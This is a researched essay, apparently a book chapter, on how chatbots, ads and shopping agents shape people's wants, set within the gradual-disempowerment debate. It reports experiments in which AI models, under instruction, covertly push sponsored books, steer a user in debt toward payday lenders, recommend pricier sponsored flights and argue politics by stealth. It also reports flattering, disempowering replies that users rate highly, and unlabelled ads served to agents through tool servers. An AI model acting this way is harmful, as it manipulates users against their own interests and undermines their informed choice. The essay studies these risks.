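For *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) set up an online bookshop for 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books. Each person browsed a catalogue of 5,495 Kindle titles and chose one to receive after the study. The software treated a random fifth of the books as sponsored.

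Some participants used an ordinary search page that put sponsored books at the top. The others talked to a chatbot running on one of five leading AI models. In one version, the chatbot listed sponsored books first but described every book neutrally. In another, it had instructions to persuade people to choose the sponsored books. The researchers also tested the persuasive version with an upfront warning and a "Sponsored" label, and separately with an instruction to hide what the chatbot was doing.

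| What participants used | Chose a sponsored book | Score for spotting sponsored books | Change in share keeping the book once told |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% | −1.2 points (not significant) |
| Chat, sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% | −3.2 points |
| Chat with persuasion | 61.2% | 17.9% | About −5 points |
| Chat with persuasion, warning and labels | 55.5% | 35.1% | −5.0 points |
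| Chat with hidden persuasion | 40.7% | 9.5% | About −5 points |

Someone choosing at random would have picked a sponsored book about 20% of the time, so the search page had little or no effect. Moving from search to chat made no significant difference either. But instructing the chatbot to persuade led about a third of participants to choose a sponsored book when they would have chosen something else with the neutral chatbot. All five models were about equally persuasive. Television advertising has a far smaller effect on familiar brands, but it doesn't control which products shoppers see or how the shop describes them.

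With ordinary persuasion, only 22.3% of participants reported any bias, though those who did were usually right about which books the chatbot was promoting. In the table, participants who saw no bias scored zero for spotting sponsored books, and everyone else scored the share of the books they named that were sponsored.

The labels and the warning lowered the persuasion rate by 5.7 points, which could be chance. Salvi and colleagues suggest that people saw the labels but did not use them to judge the chatbot's advice. The models' tactics make this plausible. They praised sponsored books in nearly every conversation, but the tactics most closely associated with success were warnings about the other books and short, flat descriptions of them. A shopper who sees a label can discount the praise for that book, but she can't easily tell that the chatbot has left out the attractions of the others.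 The models chose their own tactics in each conversation, so the link between tactics and success is only a correlation.

An earlier experiment with advertisements inside chatbot replies suggests another weakness of labels. *Ads that Talk Back* (2024) reports that many more participants tried to ask the chatbot about the advertisements, or tell it to remove them, than clicked on the link that disclosed them.

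The models were also less persuasive when they had to avoid suspicion. They criticized the other books less and tied their recommendations less closely to the reader's own tastes, and the share of readers choosing a sponsored book fell from 61% to 41%.

### Second thoughts about the book

After choosing, each participant could keep the book or take $1 instead. Only 30% to 39% of each group kept it, although the average book in the catalogue cost $7.40. The researchers then explained the experiment, said which books were sponsored, and offered the same choice again. In the groups that had faced persuasion, the share keeping the book fell by about five percentage points. If 35% had kept their book at first, roughly six in seven of them still kept it afterwards.

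Salvi and colleagues conclude that the chatbots produced genuine conviction. They are right that people did not value a book less because a chatbot had talked them into it, since the share who kept their book did not differ significantly between groups. The second offer is also close to the history test of whether a want is a person's own. But keeping the book shows only that a person still prefers it to a dollar. She could think the novel looks good and still resent how the chatbot sold it to her.

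"Conviction" is also a strong word, because about two thirds of participants preferred a dollar to the book before anyone had told them anything. Most evidently did not want their book very much, however they had found it. The chatbot changed which book people picked, but they wanted it no more than people who used the search page wanted theirs. Switching from one popular book to another is also a small change for a reader, much like the switches between brands that Solow thought advertisers could bring about.

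Choosing the sponsored books at random further reduced any loss to the reader from the switch, because on average a sponsored book suited her as well as any other book the software had found for her. A real seller would probably promote whatever paid best. That could be worse for the buyer if the product was poor or overpriced, or better if the seller earned most by matching books to readers.

Participants had one session and spent none of their own money. The researchers asked participants how likely they were to read the book, but did not check later whether they had read it or chosen similar ones. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that chatbots can change a choice, but it did not test whether they change lasting tastes.

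### Advertising in ChatGPT

OpenAI announced on 16 January 2026 that it would test advertisements in ChatGPT. Two days earlier, Google had said it had no current plans for ads in its Gemini app (Goldman, 2026, *ChatGPT tests ads as a new era of AI begins*). The test began on 9 February with American adults on the free plan and the cheap Go plan (OpenAI, 2026, *Testing ads in ChatGPT*). By August the company had extended it to countries including Britain, Brazil and Japan. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues, 2026) reports that it also expanded to 31 European markets that month.

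OpenAI chooses an advertisement based on the topic of the conversation, the user's past chats and the user's responses to earlier advertisements. Someone asking about recipes might see an advertisement for meal kits. The advertisement is labelled and appears below the answer, and advertisers cannot read the conversation. OpenAI said at the start of the test that advertisements could not appear near topics such as health or politics.

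Advertisers compete for the space in an auction. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) describes it as a second-price auction that gives extra weight to advertisements that fit the conversation. In a second-price auction, the runner-up's bid determines what the winner pays. Osmundson (2026) reports in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* that a language model infers what the user wants over several messages and runs the auction.

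Advertising in ChatGPT differs from the bookshop experiment in the way that mattered most there, because the experiment's chatbot both gave the advice and did the selling. OpenAI says that advertisements do not influence ChatGPT's answers, and outside evidence so far is consistent with that. Emma Lurie and colleagues collected 3,602 advertisements through 91 simulated accounts. Communicate Online's *ChatGPT's first Ads reveal who is seeing them* reports that the researchers found the advertisements clearly separate from the answers, and that most promoted a company rather than a particular product. The closest match in the experiment is the chatbot that put sponsored books first without praising them. This had little effect, and even that chatbot mixed the sponsored books in with its recommendations.

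Lurie and colleagues also found that accounts simulating people from richer neighbourhoods saw fewer advertisements. The odds of seeing one fell by about 2% for every extra $1,000 of median household income. Their study cannot show why, and OpenAI may not have intended the difference.

The advertisements are common when people are deciding what to buy. Kitson (2026), in *ChatGPT shows adverts for a quarter of commercial search queries*, reports that the marketing firm SE Ranking found them on 25% to 30% of commercial queries. In its guide for advertisers, *Ads in ChatGPT*, OpenAI offers to reach people "as they explore, compare, and decide". Someone who asks a chatbot about back pain and mattresses reveals that they may need a new mattress, while a television advertiser has to guess when a viewer might need one.

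OpenAI could change its policy of separating answers from advertisements. *ChatGPT Shows Ads* reports that the company plans to test more conversational advertisements. Researchers are already comparing ways to write advertisements into the answer. *LLMAdBench* (2026), for example, asks people which version of an advertisement fits more smoothly into the reply and, separately, which is easier to notice. In the bookshop experiment, changing the chatbot's instructions was enough to raise the share of people choosing sponsored books from 27% to 61%.

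### Product advice without advertisements

Chatbots also influence shoppers when nobody has paid for the answer. In September 2026, Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues asked several systems 117 product questions from real users, each three times. When ChatGPT recommended products, it stated a preference of its own in 79% of replies, with phrases such as "my pick", compared with 7% for Gemini and 2% for the AI summaries in Google Search.

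ChatGPT sounded confident in its picks, but they changed from one answer to the next. When the researchers repeated a question a few hours later, only about 18% of all the products named in the two answers appeared in both. The true overlap is somewhat higher, because the researchers counted "iPhone 14" and "Apple iPhone 14" as different products. Still, a chatbot that recommends different phones to different people is not creating demand for one particular phone. But to a shopper who asks once, the answer sounds as definite as it would if it never changed.

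Those questions went to chatbots without any known sponsor. In *Just Ask for a Table*, Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026) repeated an experiment by Wu and colleagues that tested chatbots with sponsors. They told each model that it was an assistant on a travel site that had a sponsorship agreement with three airlines. A user wanted to fly to Mumbai, and the model could recommend a sponsored flight for $1,200 to $1,500 or an unsponsored one on a similar schedule for $500 to $700. Ten open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, recommended the more expensive flight 47% of the time on average. Two older OpenAI models did so 53% of the time.

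Users could easily defend themselves by asking for a neutral comparison table first, which reduced the rates to 1% and zero. A table works well for two flights that differ mainly in price, because it shows the user both prices. It might help less with novels or holidays, where the chatbot also has to describe what each option is like.

Maier and colleagues also told the models to promote payday lenders, which make short-term loans that are usually very expensive, and then had a user describe money trouble. The open-weight models promoted the lenders in 958 of 1,000 replies, and the OpenAI models did so in all 200 of theirs. No advertiser created the user's want for relief from debt, but the model offers her a harmful way to meet it.

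Nobody knows how often people follow chatbots' advice. Tannenbaum (2026), in *Purchase Advice and Observable Buyer Responses in Real AI Conversations*, examined 67 conversations about possible purchases. The chatbot suggested something to buy or somewhere to buy it in 52 of them. The user wrote again about the same purchase in only 18 of those 52, and none of these users said what they had decided. The conversations came from a company that helps brands appear in AI answers, and the company had not selected them to be typical.

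Tannenbaum also cites a July 2026 survey in which 57.5% of Americans who used AI at least occasionally said they had bought something because a chatbot recommended it. The same share said they had decided against buying something because of information from a chatbot. People's memories of why they bought things are unreliable, but the second answer matters for Galbraith's claim about demand for goods in general, because a chatbot with no sponsor will sometimes tell people they don't need to buy something.

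### Eight weeks of covert argument

Political views can't be compared by price in a table, as products can, so a chatbot that quietly favours one side might be harder to resist. In May 2025 the chatbot Grok began bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in conversations about baseball and other unrelated subjects. Users noticed at once, but a company could bias a chatbot more subtly.

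For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot and recruited 3,160 people to use it for everyday tasks. The participants spent four weeks getting used to it. For the next eight weeks, the chatbot followed an instruction to argue against some participants' views on a universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever it could do so naturally in conversation. The others used the same chatbot without that instruction. At the end, some of them had one conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view.

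Eight weeks of covert argument moved people's views by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. A standard deviation is roughly how far a typical person's answer lies from the average. In a vote on a basic income of $1,500 a month, the covert argument would have shifted the vote by about 1 percentage point, an estimate too uncertain to distinguish from zero, and the open conversation would have shifted it by about 21.

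The covert argument failed partly because basic income seldom came up. The researchers had picked the topic because it touches on jobs, money and AI, and because few people have firm views on it. But the chatbot mentioned it in only about 3.4% of its conversations with the people it was trying to persuade. Abortion came up in only 0.04% of conversations. After five weeks, a third of the people the chatbot was trying to persuade had seen a mention of basic income. The researchers then added an economic news story and suggested topics to the site, which raised that share to 60% by the end.

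But rarity explains only part of the gap. A passing remark about basic income in a chat about household budgets is also much less persuasive than a debate on the subject. Among people who heard the argument because of the instruction, Velez and colleagues estimate an effect of 0.068 standard deviations, about a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. Participants whose habits gave the chatbot more openings heard the argument more than twice as often as those with the fewest, but their views changed no more.

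Even these remarks made participants slightly more likely to say that the chatbot was biased or trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to keep using it. A company could have its chatbot argue harder or more often, but users would then be more likely to notice. The other experiment showed a similar trade-off, since hidden persuasion sold fewer books. Outsiders could also catch the company by asking its chatbot the same questions repeatedly. They would have to use the public site, because Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues found that the version for software developers often cites quite different sources.

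The experiment's limits matter for the objection. It covered one issue, and the researchers changed only the chatbot's instructions, whereas a company could train the model itself to be more persuasive. Like the advertising experiments, it could not measure the effect of a whole environment. That effect might be much larger if most people came to rely on chatbots for news as well as advice.

### Once the conversation starts

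The open conversation was remarkably effective, and other research has also found that chatbots are very persuasive once people engage with them. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Donations are better evidence than survey answers because they cost the giver money. Professional canvassers are also hard to beat, as Working America's success in Philadelphia shows.

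Such persuasion can also make people's beliefs more accurate. Velez and colleagues cite nine trials in which conversations with AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by an average of 0.45 standard deviations. These chatbots moved people in the opposite direction from Bob in Carroll and colleagues' example, so which way a chatbot moves people depends heavily on what its makers or users ask it to do.

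A large effect straight after a conversation may not last. Velez and colleagues measured the 0.36 immediately, and the effects of political advertisements and of a month of watching CNN had mostly faded within weeks. In a side experiment before the main test, Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which they had told either to present social media favourably or to give both sides. The favourable version improved people's views of social media by 0.168 standard deviations. Three weeks later the difference was 0.101, about 60% of the original effect.

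That is the best evidence in these studies that a chatbot can change something lasting. But three weeks is a short time to form a taste, and people can think better of social media without wanting to use it more. The side experiment also resembled the open conversation more than everyday use, because the researchers chose the topic and paid people to discuss it.

In everyday use, people seldom start such conversations. Velez and colleagues quote figures from Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, for the last week of September 2026, a few weeks before the American midterm elections. About 0.5% of American conversations with Claude were about elections or voting, and about 0.01% asked for advice on how to vote. People who do ask may care more about politics than most and be harder to persuade.

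### Personal advice

People are more likely to ask a chatbot about a partner or a job than about a tax policy, and their wants in those matters are deeper. In *Who's in Charge?*, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues (2026) used software to search 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that the chatbot might be disempowering people. They looked for conversations that could distort people's picture of reality, lead them to value judgements that were not really their own, or get them to act against their values.

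Severe cases occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand, but they were much more common when people discussed relationships and other personal matters. In these cases, the chatbot agreed with users who believed others were persecuting them, passed firm moral judgement on a partner it knew only from the user's account, or wrote whole personal messages that users seemed to send unchanged.

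One in two thousand is a small share, but on a service with 100 million conversations a day it would be 50,000 conversations. The researchers counted conversations that could have had these effects, but could not see what most people did or felt afterwards. For example, someone who asks for a message to her sister may know what she wants to say and need help only with the wording.

Sharma and colleagues also found that users gave higher ratings to conversations with more potential for harm. A company that trained its chatbot to earn good ratings could unintentionally make such conversations more common, much like a company that ranks its feed by clicks. The researchers found that these conversations had become more common over time, but this alone does not show that training for approval was the cause.

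### Agents that buy on people's behalf

In all these cases, a person still makes the final choice. In *An Economy of AI Agents*, Hadfield and Koh (2025) consider what happens when AI agents, programs that can carry out multi-step tasks without supervision, act as "proxy consumers" and choose or buy products for people. A seller normally has to persuade the buyer, but a faulty agent can buy its owner something she doesn't want without changing her wants, a problem Galbraith did not have to consider.

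No owner can tell her agent everything she cares about for every product, so the agent has to guess, and some guesses will be wrong. Hadfield and Koh distinguish two kinds of harm. First, even if prices stay the same, the owner gets goods that suit her less well than those she would have picked. Second, if enough agents make mistakes, prices may stop reflecting what people want, and firms would then respond to the mistakes.

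To see when this would happen, suppose 1,000 households each want 10 kilograms of coffee a year, and every agent is equally likely to order 2 kilograms too much or 2 kilograms too little.

| How the agents' errors are related | Total coffee people want | Total coffee agents order |
|---|---|---|
| Independent of one another | 10,000 kg | Usually within about 130 kg of 10,000 kg |
| The same for every agent | 10,000 kg | 8,000 kg or 12,000 kg |

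When the agents buying coffee for households make independent errors, each household gets the wrong amount, but the errors nearly cancel out and the price stays about right. When all the agents run on the same model and make the same 20% error, the total order is also 20% too high or too low. If they order 12,000 kilograms instead of 10,000, the price rises and growers plant more coffee, although nobody wants more than before.

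Hadfield and Koh conclude that prices remain reliable if each buyer is a small part of the market and the agents' errors are independent and average zero. Human buyers do not fully meet these conditions either, because fashions and advertisements mislead many people at once. But a few companies supply the leading models, so a fault in one model could affect millions of purchases on the same day. ChatGPT's product picks are unstable, which suggests that its errors are not all identical. Random variation would largely cancel out across many buyers, but a consistent bias towards certain brands or shops would not.

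Third parties can also introduce their own bias. *Ads for Agents* (2026) studied servers that supply AI agents with tools and information, and found 226 that put advertisements in their responses. The researchers looked for five kinds of disclosure, and 42% of the advertisements had none. A person might recognise an unlabelled advertisement from its tone or design, but an agent may treat it as an ordinary search result, and the agent's owner may never see it.

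Production could also move away from human wants if AI supplies the labour, even if nobody's tastes change. Hadfield and Koh describe a model by Ely and Szentes in which machines can make either goods for people or copies of themselves. The model assumes that buyers cannot reliably tell useful machines from those that copy themselves faster, so they cannot avoid buying the faster copiers, which eventually displace the useful machines. This assumption leads to an extreme result, with AI making more AI and people consuming nothing in every stable outcome.

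Agents' mistakes can even benefit consumers. Hadfield and Koh cite work by Dai and Koh showing that sellers may lower their prices when agents' choices differ systematically from their owners' wants, and that the savings can outweigh the harm from the mistakes. This might happen if an agent gave more weight to price than its owner does. The owner would sometimes get a duller coat than she would have chosen, but might pay so much less across all her purchases that she came out ahead. Consumer sovereignty would then be a weaker account of what firms produce, even though consumers were better off. An agent could avoid some of these mistakes by checking with its owner before it buys, but every question takes up time she hoped to save.

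## Whether shaping by AI is a new loss: the dispute of 2025 and 2026

Feeds, chatbots and shopping agents can change what people choose, but parents, priests and advertisers did so long before. People who argue about gradual disempowerment therefore disagree about what AI adds. Some suggest that people never had an independent influence to lose. Others think AI continues an old trend, perhaps faster. A third group, which includes Kulveit and his co-authors, thinks AI shapes people in a different way and could remove a protection they have always had.

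### Nothing to lose, or an old trend

One contributor to *the risk of gradual disempowerment from ai*, an online discussion of the hypothesis, came close to saying that people have already lost control. The contributor wrote that "memeplexes/superagents" are already largely developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. A memeplex is a bundle of ideas that spread together, and a superagent is a body, such as a nation or a company, that behaves as if it had its own aims. On this view, a researcher who works late because she believes her country must beat China may overestimate how much control she has.

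The contributor meant this as a warning. Even if the warning is accurate about the researcher's motives, her choices still have effects. If enough researchers lost their patriotism and resigned, the project would slow, just as the manipulated autocrat's policy would fail if he stopped wanting it.

In another online exchange, a critic questioned whether people have the control that AI is supposed to take from them. The critic argued that most citizens in a liberal democracy might want a company to switch off a data centre but be unable to force it to, because the law protects the company. Someone replied that a large enough majority could get Congress to pass a law if it cared enough. The critic answered that this works only if politicians have a reason to vote as their voters wish, and that unequal power weakens that reason. But even a majority that needs two years and an election to close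 a data centre has some control, which it could lose.

The critic also thought that companies were ignoring laws and power was becoming concentrated well before AI had much to do with either. One defender of the hypothesis agreed that AI continues a trend, and traced that trend to technologies that model people and help turn money into influence, such as automated marketing. The critic doubted that this trend was more than a couple of decades old.

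In a comment on Kulveit's (2025) forum post *Gradual Disempowerment*, Matthew Barnett pointed out that groups often lose relative power as economies grow, and that few people now regret the decline of the aristocracy after the Industrial Revolution. He suggested that a gradual and peaceful loss of human power could be good from an impartial point of view.

But the aristocrats' power passed to other people, many of whom became better off. Barnett's comparison works for AI only if AI systems' gains matter morally in a similar way, or if people share in them. The next step also may not be safe, despite the long history. David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, stresses that the situation changes once society no longer needs people at all.

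### Ideas that need people to carry them

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, concede in a footnote that culture "actively shapes" preferences. They then turn from what people want to how well people live. Their argument about culture depends on how ideas spread:

1. Until now, beliefs, customs and stories have needed people to carry them and pass them on.
2. Cultures that ruined their carriers therefore tended to fail.
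3. This kept most surviving cultures within limits that people could live with.
4. AI systems can produce culture and pass it on, so a culture could keep spreading even if it ruined people.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how removing the limit could matter. Suppose each follower of a custom wins over one new person every ten years. If people can follow the custom for 30 years, each wins over three others, and it spreads. If it ruins them after five years, each wins over half a person on average, and it dies out.

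Now suppose AI systems also win over 1,000 people a year to the ruinous custom. Each year it also gains new followers equal to a tenth of its existing ones, and it loses a fifth. Gains and losses balance at 10,000 followers, so the custom survives for as long as the AI systems keep recruiting.

The same arithmetic shows that the old limit was weak. The need for carriers mainly protected survival and the ability to work, and a miserable person can have both. A habit can do great harm and still spread if the harm comes late. Most smokers, for example, live long enough to pass the habit on. The limit also did little for people whose suffering was useful to others. Serfdom lasted for centuries because serfs stayed alive and kept working.

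Still, the argument answers the social-origin version of the objection, because it holds even if people learned all their wants from their culture. They were protected because the culture depended on living followers, not because of their choices. For the same reason, the argument doesn't prove that human wants ever drove society. A critic who denies that they did could accept all four steps and agree that people have something to lose.

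The argument answers the yardstick version only by judging loss against a standard other than people's preferences. If AI-made culture led people to starve, nearly everyone would count that as a loss. But suppose it left people healthy, idle and devoted to their chatbots, and they said they were content. If alignment means satisfying preferences, as Kulveit and colleagues define it elsewhere, nothing has gone wrong. To call this a loss, Kulveit and colleagues need an account of a good life that doesn't depend on what these people want, and the point about carriers doesn't supply one.

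### The reply from demand

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes published online, accepts the point about carriers but argues that people could still limit culture through what they buy. People would no longer earn wages, but some would own capital, and AI could invest it for them. If AI systems earned no wages, all income would go to human owners. If they were paid, competition might push their wages down to the cost of the computers they run on, or governments could tax most of their income away. People would then have nearly all the money to spend on songs, films and arguments, even if AI produced nearly all of them.

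The post admits that AI may exploit people's psychological weaknesses, and gives TikTok as a current example. It argues that people who fall for this will visibly do badly and lose status and influence, while those who choose culture that helps them flourish will visibly do well, and that others, including later generations, will copy the ones who do well. The post offers this as a reason to doubt the cultural argument, not as proof that culture will stay healthy.

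Kulveit replied in the comments that economists usually take preferences as given, but that "culture is largely what sets the preferences". Whoever produces most of the culture would therefore set the demand for it. This is Galbraith's circle, applied to ideas instead of cars. Money lets people buy what they want, but it doesn't determine what they will want. In the earlier model of car sizes, the faster people's wants followed supply, the less their starting wants mattered, even though firms responded to customers as much as before.

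Kulveit's example was weaker than his argument. He wrote that anonymous accounts run from India and Pakistan influence right-wing discussion on American Twitter, and even what Elon Musk thinks, although Musk is more than ten million times richer than the people running them. He gave no evidence of how much the accounts had changed anyone's mind. They may have succeeded by telling people what they already liked to hear, in which case demand was driving supply.

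The post's author answered that people would own or control the AI systems that produce culture, and so would still control what shapes their wants. Duvenaud replied that people already produce clickbait, and that the owners would often be shareholders in companies competing to produce more of it. An owner who preferred wholesome programmes could lose her audience to a rival who did not care, so human owners might have little real choice.

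Another commenter, more hopeful about competition, argued that the court of Louis XVI read Voltaire, despite his hostility to much of what it stood for, because he was far wittier than the few writers who defended the aristocracy. AI could make wit plentiful. There is a limit to how engaging anything can be, so groups favouring human control might produce work almost as engaging as the rest even if they paid for only 1% of AI-made content. People could then choose the side they found more appealing.

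That is a good reason to doubt that the side with the larger budget must win. But it depends on people seeing both sides, and the company that ranks their feeds may decide whether they do. It also depends on people having some taste for human control before they start choosing, which those who grew up on the other 99% might not have.

The argument about copying people who flourish depends on more assumptions. It assumes that the damage is visible. Someone who watches short videos all night may look tired and lose her job, but someone whose chatbot slowly makes her more certain and less curious may look successful. It also assumes that people copy those who live well, though they might instead copy the majority or the most famous. Finally, it assumes that the copying keeps up with the technology, but families might take a generation to learn which habits to avoid, while a company can change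 its chatbot in an afternoon.

The greatest difficulty is that people also learn from culture what flourishing looks like. If AI-made culture led people to admire those who never leave their screens, people would copy the wrong examples. The reply therefore needs some signs of how well a life is going that culture cannot easily redefine. Pain, illness and loneliness are plausible candidates, but some harms would involve none of them.

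The post also presents a scenario meant to make the best case for the other side, in which companies sell AI that subtly flatters people and keeps them using it. People come to care less about hearing the truth, so companies put less effort into providing it, and some stop offering AI that is truthful about topics embarrassing to the company. The author found this more convincing than expected but doubted it would go that far, because AI has to be truthful wherever people can check its answers, and that honesty might carry over to other subjects.

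The money could also be less secure than the reply assumes. By the post's own forecast, a small fraction of people would own most of the capital, so culture would mostly follow their demand. Property also depends on a state to enforce it. Duvenaud pointed out that someone who loses her savings today can still work, whereas someone living entirely on investments might starve. English aristocrats owned the land before the Industrial Revolution but mostly missed out on the new fortunes, so people who own capital now may not own the wealth that AI creates.

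### Scenarios without resistance

Both sides of that exchange focus on customers and say little about people who organise. Jedlička (2026), a researcher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, made this his main complaint in *Why do we need social singularity?* He examined the scenario of Kulveit and colleagues and one by Atoosa Kasirzadeh in which many smaller harms from AI accumulate until society collapses. He argued that the feedback in these scenarios only makes things worse.

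*Position*, for example, describes economic power shaping culture and politics, and cultural changes altering the economy and politics in turn. Jedlička does not deny that this can happen, but he thinks people in the gradual scenarios are too passive. If AI takes people's jobs, they may strike, form parties and vote for limits on AI, which would slow the process down.

Jedlička's historical examples include the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and the Swing Riots of 1830 to 1834, in which farm workers broke threshing machines. More recently, writers have gone on strike over AI, protesters have gone on hunger strike, and others have tried to poison the data that companies use to train it. Jedlička adds that many of the workers now under threat are skilled professionals, who may be better able to organise than the Luddites were. He expects people whose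 livelihoods depend on AI to form a bloc to defend it.

Much could depend on how AI affects people's earliest attachments. Jedlička describes an experiment by Nozawa and colleagues in which children formed strong bonds within days with robots that could not speak. The robots comforted them while their mothers were away. Children who grow up with AI carers might become loyal to AI. But they might also rebel against it, because people often try to regain a freedom they value when they feel it is threatened, which psychologists call reactance.

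If enough people act on what they expect AI to do, their expectations could change the outcome. Jedlička calls an upheaval of this kind a "social singularity" if it is strong enough to redirect AI development, possibly before the feared technology exists. Predicting gradual disempowerment could then help prevent it by alarming people in time.

History gives some support to this picture. Kulveit had used the British King as an example of how people can lose real power but keep its outward form. Britain's tax authority still collects money in the King's name, although he has little say over it. A commenter objected that British kings did not lose their power quietly. Charles I fought Parliament and was executed, James II lost his throne, and later kings, with these examples before them, gave way peacefully.

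Jedlička makes a strong case that people would resist, but not that they would succeed. He accepts that the direct effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived. Strikes work because employers need the strikers, and Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to remove that need. They suggest that AI could also help a government's security forces put down a revolution. Resistance is therefore most promising early, while companies and governments still need the people who object.

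Reactance also requires people to notice the threat. A law that bans a popular hobby will provoke protests, but a feed that gradually makes the hobby seem dull may not. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that the slowness of the process is reassuring, because people could study the problem as it developed and use AI to help solve it. That is reasonable for unemployment, which governments measure every month, but less convincing for a change in what people care about, because the change could also make them less interested in reversing it.

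### Five kinds of shaping compared

Whether AI differs from earlier influences depends partly on features that people can compare. Kulveit and colleagues point to the speed of AI-driven culture, its ability to adapt to each person and the difficulty of opting out. The table also compares how many rivals each influence has and whether it needs people to carry it. Its entries are rough judgements about typical cases.

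| Influence | Rival influences | Tailoring to the person | Speed of feedback | Need for human carriers | Noticing and leaving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parents | Few at first, many later | Very high | Immediate, over many years | Complete | Hard for a small child, easier for an adult |
| Mass advertising | Many sellers | Low | Weeks or months | Moderate: people make the advertisements and spread fashions | Easy to recognise, hard to avoid altogether |
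| State propaganda | Few or none if the state controls the media | Low | Slow, and fear distorts it | High: officials, teachers and broadcasters | Often easy to recognise, sometimes dangerous to escape |
| Feeds | Many people post, but few companies do the ranking | High | Seconds | Moderate: people still write many posts, but software ranks them | Ranking is hard to notice, and leaving may mean losing contacts |
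| Chatbots | A few leading companies | Very high | Within the conversation | Low: software writes each message | Hidden bias is hard to notice, and leaving is easy unless work depends on the chatbot |

A useful test of each influence in the table is whether it faces the restraints Hayek saw on producers: rivals, the consumer's own choice and the influence of other people.

Hayek's restraints barely apply to parents. A small child has few other influences and cannot choose a different family, yet hardly anyone thinks that upbringing as such robs children of something. Parents usually want their children to do well, and children later meet other people and can reject what they learned at home. The restraints therefore measure how much power an influence has, but not whether that power serves the person's good. A chatbot with a parent's knowledge of its user would be less worrying if its maker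 gained only when the user did well.

Mass advertising mostly passes the test, at least for the choice between brands. State propaganda removes rivals and choice, but the state has more trouble stopping family and friends from talking. It also needs thousands of teachers and broadcasters, some of whom will quietly do the job badly. Human carriers can refuse, which is a practical advantage regardless of whether a culture ruins them.

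Feeds show a user plenty of other people to learn from, but the software selects which ones she sees. A producer therefore partly controls whose examples reach her.

A careful user can put the same question to two rival chatbots, but if both companies train their chatbots to please users, both may produce the same flattery. The influence of friends could weaken too. If a woman asks a chatbot and then a friend whether to leave her job, and the friend has already asked the same chatbot, she gets the same opinion twice. Unlike any earlier influence in the table, a chatbot company can also combine a parent's attention to one person with a broadcaster's reach, and change every conversation by altering one set of instructions.

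That supports the view that AI changes the kind of shaping, but it describes only what the technology makes possible. The restraints were still working fairly well in 2026, when a chatbot that argued covertly for eight weeks had almost no effect on people's views. The experiments do not show that chatbot companies can determine what people want, although openly persuasive chatbots come closer to doing so than television advertisements did.

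### Welfare economics when AI has shaped the wants

Elija Perrier's *Post-AGI Economies*, from April 2026, tries to state what would have to be true for markets to serve people well in such conditions. It revises the theorem that competitive markets reach an efficient outcome. Perrier argues that satisfying a want someone else induced is not worth the same as satisfying one the person formed herself. He therefore adds the condition that nobody may manipulate another person's beliefs or the way she forms her preferences unless prices compensate for it or institutions govern it.

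In one of his examples, an AI company sells a service and also uses technology that changes what its customers want. The customers can be worse off even if the service is cheap and supply equals demand. If the condition fails, the theorem no longer guarantees an efficient outcome, although the outcome may still be efficient.

Perrier's remedies are the usual ones for pollution, such as taxes, liability and regulation. If each manipulative message earns the company 15 cents and does 20 cents' worth of harm to the recipient, a charge of 20 cents a message would make sending it unprofitable. But somebody has to measure that harm, and, as with advertising, the answer may depend on whether they judge it by the person's wants from before or after the message.

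Perrier accepts that manipulation is an ordinary market failure, but argues that AI makes it more common and larger because companies can treat the forming of preferences as an engineering target. On his view, the theory needs no new type of failure, but it can no longer treat this one as a minor exception.

His companion paper from June, also called *Post-AGI Economies*, deals with the second theorem of welfare economics. Roughly, this theorem holds that under suitable conditions a government can reach any efficient outcome by redistributing money and then letting people trade. Suppose a government gives a poor household $100 a month and expects it to spend the money on heating. Before the household spends the money, an AI system persuades it that it needs a new phone. The government's plan then fails, although the budget and prices have not changed.

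Perrier calls this a "manipulation externality" if one party's action changes another's preferences enough to upset the plan, and nobody has anticipated, priced, compensated for or regulated the change. If the family bought a new boiler instead because a public notice warned them that their old one was dangerous, their change of mind would not count. The definition thus separates a strategic attempt to change someone's wants from ordinary learning, whereas an objection to every socially formed want covers both.

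However, Perrier's condition also counts a change in preferences as benign if, afterwards, the household can afford nothing it likes better than what the plan gave it. If the plan left a family in a cold house and an AI system taught them to like the cold, that change would count as benign. Perrier means only that such a change does not disturb the plan, not that it is good for the family. The case is still troubling, because his condition cannot detect an adaptive preference, and it might be easier for an AI system to lower people's hopes than to meet them.

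*A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* would catch that case because it defines value as a lasting improvement in people's capacity to flourish, compared with what would have happened otherwise, and does not treat contentment as the final measure. Its author, Keyun Ruan, counts health, relationships and control over one's own aims as part of flourishing. An AI assistant could fail this test by doing exactly what its user asked while gradually making her less able to change her mind about what to ask for.

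Ruan also sets minimum levels that other gains cannot offset, so a great deal of extra entertainment would not make up for the loss of basic health or autonomy. These minimums are harder for a manipulative system to meet than a target number of satisfied customers. But Ruan wants the people affected to help choose them, and by then AI may have shaped their opinions too.

The problem is less serious for some standards than for others. People with very different tastes could agree that a good system leaves its users healthy and able to stop using it. They are less likely to agree on how much time a good life leaves for friends. A society could set the first kind of standard early and keep debating the second.

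### The wish to stay in control

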